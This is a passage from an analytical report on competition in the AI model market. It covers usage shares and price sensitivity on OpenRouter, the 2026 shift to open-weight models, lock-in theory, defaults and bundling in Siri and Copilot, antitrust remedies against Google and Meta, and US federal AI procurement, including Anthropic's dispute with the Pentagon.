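Demirer and colleagues also studied OpenRouter, and added records from companies that bought models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They measured capability with the Intelligence Index, a combination of eight benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Among models with the same index score, open ones were about 90% cheaper (87% in the underlying regression).

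Most customers did not buy the most capable model available. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the index, but 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, and half went to models scoring 0.44 or less. The models people used for programming were the most capable on average, scoring 0.51, while those used for translation averaged 0.32. This supports a modest version of the best-value theory, in which buyers pay for enough capability to do the job and little more. The theory doesn't explain the dominated choices, because those customers could have bought more capability for less money.

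On OpenRouter, as on Vercel's gateway, the price customers paid did not rise with the seriousness of the work. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (making web pages rank higher in search results) and 16 cents for legal questions.

Different models led in different kinds of work, so OpenRouter as a whole looked less concentrated than it was for any one purpose. Demirer and colleagues' figures for 2025 imply an effective number of about 1.3 models for translation, compared with between two and just over three for programming, health and marketing. A fault in the leading translation model could therefore have affected most of the translation on the platform while barely changing the overall error rate.

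In the Azure records, the share of companies using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of the companies using several models still put over 90% of their use into one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these companies were mostly trying the other models out. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so the finding is weak evidence of whether companies were loyal to one developer over another.

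### Two estimates of price sensitivity

Economists measure how buyers respond to price with an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is −1.11, so a 10% price cut goes with about 12% more tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter and a16z's study of 100 trillion tokens, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The estimates differ because they compare different things.

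Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model. Suppose two companies host DeepSeek-V3 and one cuts its price by 10%. Both sell the same model, so if customers move to the cheaper host, the price is probably the reason. The elasticity of −1.11 measures this movement between hosts. It doesn't show how many customers would leave Claude for DeepSeek.

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted models by price and total use, then fitted a nearly flat line through them. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers, which hides the effect of price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet was used about one and a half times as much. Qwen 2 7B, a small and much weaker model, cost about a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini was used nearly 6,000 times as much. The line doesn't show what would happen if one of these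 models became cheaper and nothing else changed, so it can't support Aubakirova and colleagues' inference that demand is not very sensitive to price.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −0.55 when they ignored differences between models and −1.08, about twice as large, when they allowed for those differences.

Even −1.11 is surprisingly small for identical models, because the cheapest host would take nearly all the business if customers cared only about price. Hosts also differ in reliability, in how they use customers' data and especially in speed. About 14% of hosts were more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. OpenRouter's software also selects the host unless the customer does, and it favours cheap ones, so some of the measured response to price comes from the software rather than from customers.

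Demirer and colleagues also ask whether cheaper tokens lead customers to spend more in total, which would require the price elasticity of total demand to be greater than 1 in size. Customers change hosts more readily than they change how much AI they use, so that elasticity must be less than 1.11. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run, though over several years companies can find new uses for cheaper models.

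Neither study shows what would happen if Anthropic or OpenAI halved its prices, because closed models' prices hardly ever change. Vercel's figures for August 2026 give some indication of how customers respond to price. Anthropic's Opus 5 cost about half as much per token as its Fable 5, and nine in ten teams using Fable 5 cut back on it. More of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model, TechCentral.ie reports. These customers responded to price, but many stayed with the same developer.

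### Turnover among leading models

Leading models lose their position quickly. According to Demirer and colleagues, the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its tokens. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February.

Developers' positions change too. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) analysed a year of OpenRouter's figures. The American developer xAI led for three months in late 2025 and then dropped out of the top five. DeepSeek fell from the top three in the summer of 2025 to seventh in March 2026. It released its V4 models in late April and was first by June.

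A new model often takes use from the same developer's previous model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and Demirer and colleagues saw little change in use of rival models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not at the frontier, grew without a visible drop in use of other models. Other events could have affected these before-and-after comparisons, but they suggest that a developer can keep its market position as newer models replace older ones.

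Some customers stay with a particular model. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. People who started later left sooner. The researchers think the early users had found the first model that could do a particular job, and then built their systems around it. Another explanation may be that people who adopt a model at launch are heavier users.

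### The reversal of 2026

Aubakirova and colleagues found that by late 2025, open-weight models accounted for about a third of the tokens processed through OpenRouter. Much of the growth came from Chinese open models, whose share had been as low as 1.2% in one week of late 2024. They described an open-weight share of roughly 30% as an equilibrium, but it lasted only a few months.

The Shanghai company MiniMax released M2.5 in February 2026, and by the end of the month it was the most used model on OpenRouter, with 2.45 trillion tokens a week, or about 20% of the total, according to ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026). It cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Dataconomy reports that M2.5 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, scoring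 80.2% to Opus's 80.8%. Some of M2.5's use came from giveaways by coding tools such as Cline. But JDN calculates that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic over the year, so giveaways can't explain the wider shift to Chinese models.

*OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), an online compilation of OpenRouter's daily figures for the ten biggest developers, shows open models' share rising from 40% in March to 60% by mid-June, with closed models making up the rest. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found a larger open share, 69.1%, in early June, counting only tokens from models he could identify as open or closed.

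In the latest week, 23–29 November 2026, OpenRouter processed 252 trillion tokens, 100 trillion of them through DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). That model and the previous version of V4.1 Flash together had 45% of all tokens. The published figures cover only the top models, but if the listed models from Tencent and Z.ai are also open-weight, open-weight models had at least 62%.

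| Period | Open-weight share of OpenRouter tokens | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 25% | Whole platform | Demirer and colleagues |
| May–September 2025 | 21% on average | Whole platform | Nagle and Yue |
| August 2025 | 45% | Whole platform | Demirer and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | About 33% | Whole platform | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 25% | Whole platform | Demirer and colleagues |
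| March 2026 | 40% | Ten biggest developers | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
| Early June 2026 | 69% | Models identified as open or closed | Tunguz |
| Mid-June 2026 | 60% | Ten biggest developers | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
| 23–29 November 2026 | At least 45%, probably over 60% | Top models only | Calculated from etnet |

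The 2025 figures disagree even though they all come from OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue never found open models' share above 30%, while Demirer and colleagues' chart reaches 45% in August, contradicting their own introduction, which puts the share consistently below 30%. The studies may have treated free models differently. The rise between 2025 and mid-2026 is almost certainly real because it is larger than most of these disagreements, but small movements within the series mean little.

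Open models were already cheap in 2025, so price alone can't explain the timing of the change. The models had also become more capable. In the summer of 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, four points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*. Customers were also using models for different work. ITC.ua reports that programming grew from 11% to over 50% of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025, and that agents now produce more than half of all output tokens. Long agent jobs run up large bills, so customers have more reason to compare prices. Amazon, Uber, Walmart and other companies have capped employees' use of AI or steered them towards cheaper models, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*.

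Competition between hosts has also kept pushing prices down. More than 40 companies now offer V4.1-Flash-1017 through OpenRouter. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that customers pay an average of less than one cent per million input tokens, partly because repeated input costs so little.

As open models gained share, use also became concentrated in one of them. The leading model had about 10% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week to 15 June, according to NDTV Profit, and 24% in early October, based on totals Chu reported in the Global Times. Its share was 31% in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and 40% a week later. Counting each model as one system, the effective number of systems was at least 12 in June and about 5.6 in late November. Many companies can host an open model and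 compete on price, but they all run the same weights, so a fault in V4.1-Flash-1017, the leading model in late November, would have affected 40% of the platform's tokens.

The leading models of 2026 have been no more secure than earlier ones. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 took first place in the week to 25 October, soon after its release, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Weekly use of the version it replaced fell from 41 trillion tokens in early October to 13.5 trillion by late November. DeepSeek kept the lead by replacing its own model, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2025.

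### What is left of the 2025 puzzle

Nagle and Yue asked why so few people used cheap open models that matched closed ones. They expected organisations to adopt open models eventually, as had happened with open-source software. Open models' share of tokens is no longer small on OpenRouter or, by August 2026, on Vercel's gateway. Lasting distrust of open or Chinese models now looks like a poor explanation for the earlier low use, at least among developers who use these platforms.

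But the customers who made dominated choices in 2025 may not be the ones who moved. OpenRouter processed about 7 trillion tokens a week in late November 2025, Yicai Global reports, and closed models handled roughly two-thirds of them. By mid-June 2026 the ten biggest developers' models were processing about 42 trillion a week, and closed models handled 40% of that. Weekly use of open models therefore grew about tenfold, but use of closed models also more than tripled, so much of the open models' gain must have been new work.

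Spending on Vercel's gateway supports the same conclusion. Anthropic received most of that spending every month from December 2025 until at least August 2026, even as open-weight models overtook closed ones in tokens. That August, closed models still carried a price premium per token about as large as the one Nagle and Yue had found on OpenRouter a year earlier.

Some of this premium fits the best-value theory. The best closed models still score higher than the best open ones, and a customer with a hard problem may pay for the difference. Nagle and Yue's puzzle was the spending on closed models that scored lower and cost more than an open rival. Repeating their calculation with 2026 prices and scores would show how much spending still goes to such models. The result would be more convincing if it used the cost per finished job instead of per token.

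OpenRouter and Vercel are also places where capability and price should matter more than usual, because their customers are mostly developers who can compare hundreds of models and switch by changing a line of code. Yet in 2025 many of these customers paid more for models that scored worse. Capability and price probably matter less to an office worker whose employer has already chosen the assistant, or to someone who sees an AI answer above their search results without having asked for one.

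## Defaults, integration and the cost of switching

An AI system built into a phone's operating system, an office suite, a browser, a messaging service or a cloud account can gain a large market share even if users don't prefer it to its rivals. Defaults, bundling and switching costs can each produce this result, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

A default lasts because people don't change it, as when someone keeps their browser's preset search engine even though switching would take a minute. Bundling means supplying two products together, so whoever buys one also gets the other. If an office suite includes an assistant at no extra charge, even a customer who compares carefully has reason to pay $20 a month for a rival only if it is worth at least $20 a month more to them than the included one.

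Switching costs keep customers who have compared the options and would rather leave. A company that changes models may have to rewrite its prompts (the instructions its software sends to the model), repeat its tests, reconnect its data and retrain its staff. Suppose this takes 200 hours at $100 an hour, and the new model would save $2,000 a month. The move would cost $20,000 and take ten months to pay for itself, which is a long time in a market where the leading models change within months.

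### Arthur's model of lock-in

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how small early events can decide a whole market when each technology improves as more people adopt it. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and the next to arrive is equally likely to be of either type. Each adopter chooses once, and values a technology at

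value = personal preference + *r* × (number of earlier adopters)

where *r* is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. This benefit can come from the makers' growing experience or from a network of users. In the encyclopedia article *path dependence*, the example is a railway's track gauge, which becomes more valuable as more connecting railways use it.

Suppose everyone values their favourite at 20 units more than the alternative, and *r* is 1. Until one technology is 20 adopters ahead, everyone takes their favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability (a random walk). When A's lead reaches 20, its popularity offsets the preference of those who like B, and they choose A too (assuming ties go to the leader). From then on A wins every adopter. B does the same if it gets 20 ahead.

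Let *P*(*d*) be the probability that A eventually wins when its lead is *d*. The next adopter moves the lead up or down by one, so

*P*(*d*) = ½ *P*(*d* + 1) + ½ *P*(*d* − 1)

Each probability is the average of its two neighbours, so *P* must rise in a straight line from 0 at *d* = −20 to 1 at *d* = 20:

*P*(*d*) = (*d* + 20) / 40

From an even start, each technology wins with probability 20/40, or one half. If A's maker gives away 10 copies before anyone else has chosen, A starts with a lead of 10 and wins with probability 30/40, or 75%, even though its quality hasn't changed. From an even start, the market takes 400 adoptions on average to lock in, so 10 free copies are a small expense for that advantage. AI companies that offer governments their assistants for almost nothing may hope for a similar effect.

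The result depends on increasing returns. If each adoption made a technology less attractive, for example through congestion, a large lead would push new adopters towards the other technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online analysis of the mathematics, shows that the lead would shrink whenever it reached a barrier, and the market would stay shared.

Arthur concludes that a market can lock in to a technology that isn't the most efficient, that the winner can't be predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo the outcome. Expectations can make lock-in more likely, because people who think a technology will win have a reason to choose it early.

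### Liebowitz and Margolis's reply

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that lasting lock-in to an inferior technology is rare. They accepted that early events can influence which technology wins. But if the benefit of switching to a better technology exceeds the cost, somebody can profit by arranging the switch. The better technology's owner can sell it cheaply at first, rent it out so that customers risk little, or pay their switching costs. Arthur's basic model leaves this out because nobody in it owns the technologies or sets their prices.

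They also disputed the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, arguing that there was only poor evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. In their view, a market has failed only if people could have known about a better option at the time and moving to it would have been worth the cost. By that standard, the company in the example above isn't making a mistake when it keeps its old model because a saving of $2,000 a month may not last ten months.

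Arthur's model also depends on popularity continuing to add value. If the benefit from earlier adopters stopped growing at 15 units, it could never outweigh a preference worth 20, and people would keep choosing the technology they preferred however far ahead the other got.

### Lock-in and language models

For individual models, the evidence so far favours Liebowitz and Margolis. Giveaways helped MiniMax's M2.5 reach the top of OpenRouter in early 2026 but didn't keep it there. Adopters in Arthur's theory choose only once, whereas a customer of a routing service can choose again with every request. Customers also gain little from using the same model as each other, since two programmers can work together even if one uses Claude and the other DeepSeek.

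Popularity may help a developer more than it helps any one of its models. It brings in revenue and data for training the next model, and it encourages other companies to build tools that work with the developer's products. This resembles Arthur's mechanism, but DeepSeek's fall and recovery on OpenRouter within a year suggest the advantage is limited.

Assistants and agents are probably becoming harder to replace. A chatbot that answers isolated questions is easy to replace, but a company that replaces an agent after a year has to teach the new one how it files invoices and give it access to the company's email, calendar and accounts. Common standards for connecting models to other software reduce the work of reconnecting, but they don't transfer what the old agent has learned. If vendors let customers export an agent's memory in a form that rivals could use, switching might stay easy.

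Integration also affects what an assistant can do. The new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, indexes the texts, emails, notes and calendar entries on an iPhone, according to News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026). It can tell the phone's owner the deadline for cancelling a hotel booking for a refund, which a more capable model couldn't do without access to the same messages. Users who stay with Siri for this reason are choosing the more useful product, but its advantage comes from Apple's control of the phone rather than from the model.

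### What happens when a search default changes

The best causal evidence on defaults comes from web search. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with American desktop users on why Google's market share is so large. The researchers made some Google users choose between search engines, paid others to try Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and changed a third group's default from Google to Bing.

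Allcott and colleagues reported in the 2025 version of their paper that making people choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. If the small effort of changing a setting had been keeping many people with Google, more would have left when they had to choose anyway.

Using Bing had a larger effect. People who accepted the payment thought better of Bing afterward, and 33% of them preferred to keep using it, according to *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. These people had agreed to try Bing, so they may have been less attached to Google than those who refused. But the change in their opinions suggests that many Google users underestimate Bing, which they rarely see. In a summary for ProMarket, the researchers write that Google's results are better, but by less than consumers think.

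Many of the people whose default changed to Bing didn't switch back. Allcott and colleagues attribute this to inattention, since people who know how to change a setting may still not get round to it. They estimate from a model of demand that removing all these frictions would double Bing's market share. Google would still be well ahead, so defaults and mistaken beliefs explain only part of its lead.

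These effect sizes may not hold for AI assistants. The finding that switching costs matter little is the least likely to carry over to an agent with a year of memory, because search engines store little that a user would miss. Many people also use several assistants side by side, so they have the experience of alternatives that Google's users lacked. The experiment covered individuals on their own computers, whereas employers usually choose which assistants people use at work.

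The findings on inattention and beliefs probably carry over better. An AI model is harder to judge than a page of links, and its quality changes every few months, so opinions easily go out of date. Participants in the experiment could see Bing's name on the page, but someone using an assistant may have no sign that the model inside it has changed.

### Gemini inside Siri

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Google's Gemini. Apple presented the new Siri that June as part of iOS 27, the iPhone operating system due for public release in the autumn. *Apple's AI Reboot* (aicentral) cites a November 2025 Bloomberg report that Apple would pay roughly $1 billion a year, but neither company has confirmed the price.

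It is less clear how much of Siri runs on Gemini itself. According to Android Central's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini*, Apple says that it trains its own models, refines them with techniques from Gemini, and runs every request either on the device or in its private cloud. But aicentral reports that the hardest requests go to a custom Gemini model on Google's servers. Both could be right if Apple counts computers it rents from Google as part of its private cloud, but that is a guess. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, has said that Google is Apple's preferred cloud provider for developing the models, according to MacTech's *Google confirms that Gemini will power the upcoming, more personalized version* (2026).

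MacTech also cites a report by The Information that Apple may distill Gemini into smaller models, with access to Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers. Those models could run on a phone without connecting to Google.

The difference affects Gemini's deployment leverage. If Siri sends requests to a model that Google maintains, changes to that model affect Siri's answers immediately. If Apple has made a separate model, a flaw in Gemini might pass into it during training, but Google's correction would reach Siri only when Apple updated that model. Counting every Siri user as a Gemini user would therefore overstate how much Google can change, even though Gemini influenced their answers.

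The agreement also separates the cost of switching assistants from the cost of switching models. An iPhone owner who leaves Siri loses its access to their messages and calendar, and may need a different phone to find an equally integrated assistant. Apple can replace Gemini with another supplier's model and keep Siri's name, its interface and most of its users, so lock-in to Siri doesn't protect Gemini. Apple would have to test and adapt the replacement, but its customers would hardly need to do anything.

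### The choice of models in Copilot

Microsoft's Copilot reaches many employees as part of the office software their employer already buys. It originally relied on OpenAI's models. In September 2025 Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude models in some Copilot features if a customer's administrator allowed them, but OpenAI's models remained the default.

Which model an employee uses therefore depends on Microsoft's default and the employer's permission. Microsoft can change the default for many companies at once. Offering a second model makes it easier for customers to switch models, since they can try Claude without buying another product or moving their documents, but it probably also makes them less likely to leave Copilot. A developer that wants to reach these employees has to persuade Microsoft first.

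This arrangement also affects how many different models people use. If Microsoft offered four models and 95% of Copilot requests went to the default, the effective number of systems would be about 1.1. The other three models would matter mainly as fallbacks when the default failed.

### The Google search remedies

In 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had broken antitrust law by paying to be the default search engine on iPhones and other devices. His remedies also cover exclusive distribution of AI products, including assistants. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that AI chatbots increasingly do the same job as search engines, and that Google must not use its dominance in search to take over the chatbot market.

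The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) applies to AI products that answer questions on a wide range of topics. Google may not refuse to license its Play Store, or any other app, to a phone maker that won't install Gemini, and it may not pay a phone maker to keep rival assistants off its devices. Agreements under which Google pays for placing Gemini in the United States must end within a year. A separate clause on Apple, which names Siri, bars Google from making payment for one default on an Apple device depend on getting another. Apple must also be free to promote rival AI products.

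Google had asked for looser rules on AI that would let it offer apps such as Maps and YouTube only to phone makers that carried Gemini exclusively. It argued that it had no market power in AI and that Microsoft did something similar with Copilot. The court found that Microsoft had integrated Copilot into Edge and Bing, but saw no evidence that Microsoft made access to other applications conditional on Copilot. The judge added that the remedies were meant to let others compete, regardless of what Google's rivals were allowed to do.

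He rejected the strongest proposals, which were to ban payments for defaults, require choice screens on devices, and force Google to sell its Chrome browser. The search experiment supports him on choice screens, since few people switched when made to choose. His decision on payments is harder to defend. Sharma (2026) argues in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that limits on contracts will achieve little while Google can pay to be the default for both search and AI, and notes that the court itself expected no rival to outbid Google. The experiment suggests that many users would stay with a new default if Apple chose one. The annual deadline therefore gives rivals something valuable to bid for, but few could afford it.

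It is unclear whether the one-year limit applies to the multi-year Gemini licence for Siri, which the companies announced five weeks after the judgment. The limit covers AI products "offered by Google", and Siri is Apple's product. Apple is also reportedly paying Google, rather than the reverse. But the judgment treats preferential licensing terms as a form of payment, so a discount from Google in return for using Gemini might count. The terms of the licence are not public.

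The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026 and last six years unless the court changes that, but all sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple chose Google's search engine on merit and that AI companies such as OpenAI should receive none of the search data it must share (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). Antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states say that without a ban on payments, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its past gains (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

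AI companies may gain access to Google's search results. In November 2026 a technical committee told the judge that Google could supply the results while blocking "grounding", the use of search results to support a model's answers (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). With that restriction, an AI company could offer its users a search page but couldn't use Google's results to make its chatbot more accurate.

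### WhatsApp's terms for chatbots

The European case is about shutting rivals out of a service people already use. Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT and other assistants inside WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through a connection designed for businesses. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from that connection, leaving only its own, Meta AI. OpenAI said 50 million people were using ChatGPT through WhatsApp (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). Authorities in Italy and Brazil acted first and secured exemptions for their own countries.

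The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's ban on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp. Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp in March 2026 for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee so high that it had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta said it would appeal. It faces fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys the order (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

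This is an interim order, so the Commission only had to show a probable infringement and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that the law treats withdrawing access more strictly than refusing it from the start. A company that has never given rivals access usually has to do so only if they can't compete without it. Meta had opened WhatsApp voluntarily, which made the case against it easier. The rule may have the unfortunate effect of making it legally safer for a platform that wants to favour its own assistant never to admit others.

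Meta denies that WhatsApp is an important way for chatbots to reach people, and complains that the order gives some of the world's largest companies free use of a product that European businesses pay for. The first argument is somewhat persuasive for ChatGPT, which has its own app and a far larger audience outside WhatsApp. Smaller services, such as Luzia and Poke, are more vulnerable to losing access. People could use both in WhatsApp before the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*. The full decision, published in October 2026, rejects Meta's claims that rivals didn't need the access and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

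The order leaves Meta AI as WhatsApp's built-in assistant, so people still have to seek out its rivals. The search experiment suggests that most won't, though 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp before the ban.

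## Procurement by governments and companies

Employees often can't switch to another chatbot the way a WhatsApp user who dislikes Meta AI can, because their employer decides which AI systems they may use at work. One decision can change the tools of a whole department at once. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its workforce Claude in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. It disabled Claude after a presidential order in February 2026 and was using it again by October.

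### The steps of a federal purchase

An agency first sets out a requirement describing what the product must do. The wording can decide the winner, since many suppliers could meet a requirement for a chatbot that drafts and summarises, but only Anthropic could meet one for Claude. Agencies also get some AI without setting a requirement for it. The blog k4i, summarising a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes facility-management software whose supplier added a chatbot as a bonus. The Department of Veterans Affairs ordered medical software with AI already built in. An agency that buys AI this way may never compare the model with an alternative.

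Next, a cloud service generally needs security authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks how well the service protects government data. The High level allows sensitive but unclassified work. FedRAMP doesn't test whether a model's answers are correct.

A developer can seek authorisation for its own product or sell through a cloud provider that already has it. Claude for Government became generally available with FedRAMP High authorisation on 30 September 2026, and agencies can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's authorised clouds, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Authorisation allows agencies to buy a product but doesn't oblige them to. Anthropic says that some Claude models on Amazon's cloud are authorised for certain Defense Department work, but the department has ordered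 Claude off its systems.

The agency also needs a contract vehicle, an existing agreement that lets it place an order without negotiating every term from scratch. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs one called the Multiple Award Schedule, which lets agencies buy from pre-approved vendors (MeriTalk). GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule in August 2025 (GSA, 2025). Agencies that wanted the first cheap Claude offer had to order it through one reseller, Carahsoft.

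After the agency agrees a price, it decides which staff get access. When the contract runs out, it must renew, invite competing bids or turn the product off. A supplier that fails at any of these steps can lose every user in the agency, however much those users like the product.

### OneGov's almost free year

GSA's OneGov programme uses the whole government's buying power to negotiate standard prices. In August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each (GSA, 2025). Six days later it announced a $1 offer for Claude (GSA, 2025), and Google offered Gemini for even less. All of these offers had end dates, and Anthropic extended its own to 31 October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). The table combines those announcements with the new terms published by GSA and OpenAI and with *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic,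 touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

| Product | First offer | Next offer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency, announced August 2025 | 50% off tokens and no licence fee, 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per user, August 2025 to 31 October 2026 | 40% off tokens, announced 27 October 2026, no stated end date |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency, until 15 November 2026 | None announced by 27 October 2026 |

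According to GSA, the first offers were made because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. For the developers, the offers were a cheap way to get civil servants used to a product, much like the free copies in Arthur's model of lock-in. But three rivals made almost the same offer at almost the same time, and an agency could accept all of them, so none of the three can have gained much of a head start from its price.

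GSA says its AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion by September 2026 and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee. If GSA measures savings against normal prices, the total includes software that agencies would never have bought at full price. The 3.5 million figure counts employees with access, whether or not they use the software.

The October agreements charge by the token instead of by the user or agency, which can greatly change the bill. At $1 per user, a hypothetical agency with 10,000 staff paid $10,000 for the year. Suppose each person now uses a million tokens a month, at an average price of $3 per million after the 40% discount from $5. The agency would pay $360,000 a year, 36 times as much. If 100 of those people started running agents that use 200 million tokens a month each, the bill would triple to about $1.1 million.

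The analyst firm Gartner warns that token-based bills are hard to predict because vendors don't explain clearly how they count tokens, Wilkinson reports. Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester also says that a few heavy users drive most of the cost. Token billing also gives agencies a reason to choose smaller models, a reason they didn't have when every model cost almost nothing.

### Where federal AI money goes

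The $1 offers would hardly have shown up in official spending figures. Even if all 3.5 million employees had taken up a $1 product, the government would have paid $3.5 million. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* puts the government's total commitments to AI contracts in 2026 at $7.2 billion, about 2,000 times as much, and reports a 966% increase from $355 million in 2024. The $355 million is probably wrong, because a 966% increase to $7.2 billion implies a starting figure of about $675 million, which Brookings gave in an earlier study.

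The potential value of the federal AI contracts, which is what agencies could spend if they used every option, was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9% of the potential value, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, leaving about $1 billion for the rest of the government. Ranking AI suppliers by federal contract value would therefore mostly rank defence contractors, and would show very little about which AI assistants civil servants use.

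### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Anthropic was also the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. By early 2026 it had one of the strongest positions in defence of any AI company.

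Anthropic lost that position over its terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products.

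On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith was not such an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Her order blocked the wider ban but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

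The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The law at issue covers anyone who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant for hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

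The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivering it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It treated a source of deployment leverage as a security risk, since a developer that can change a model for all its users can also change it against one customer's wishes. National Law Review points out that the same reasoning could apply to any software company that sends updates or can cut off a customer for not paying.

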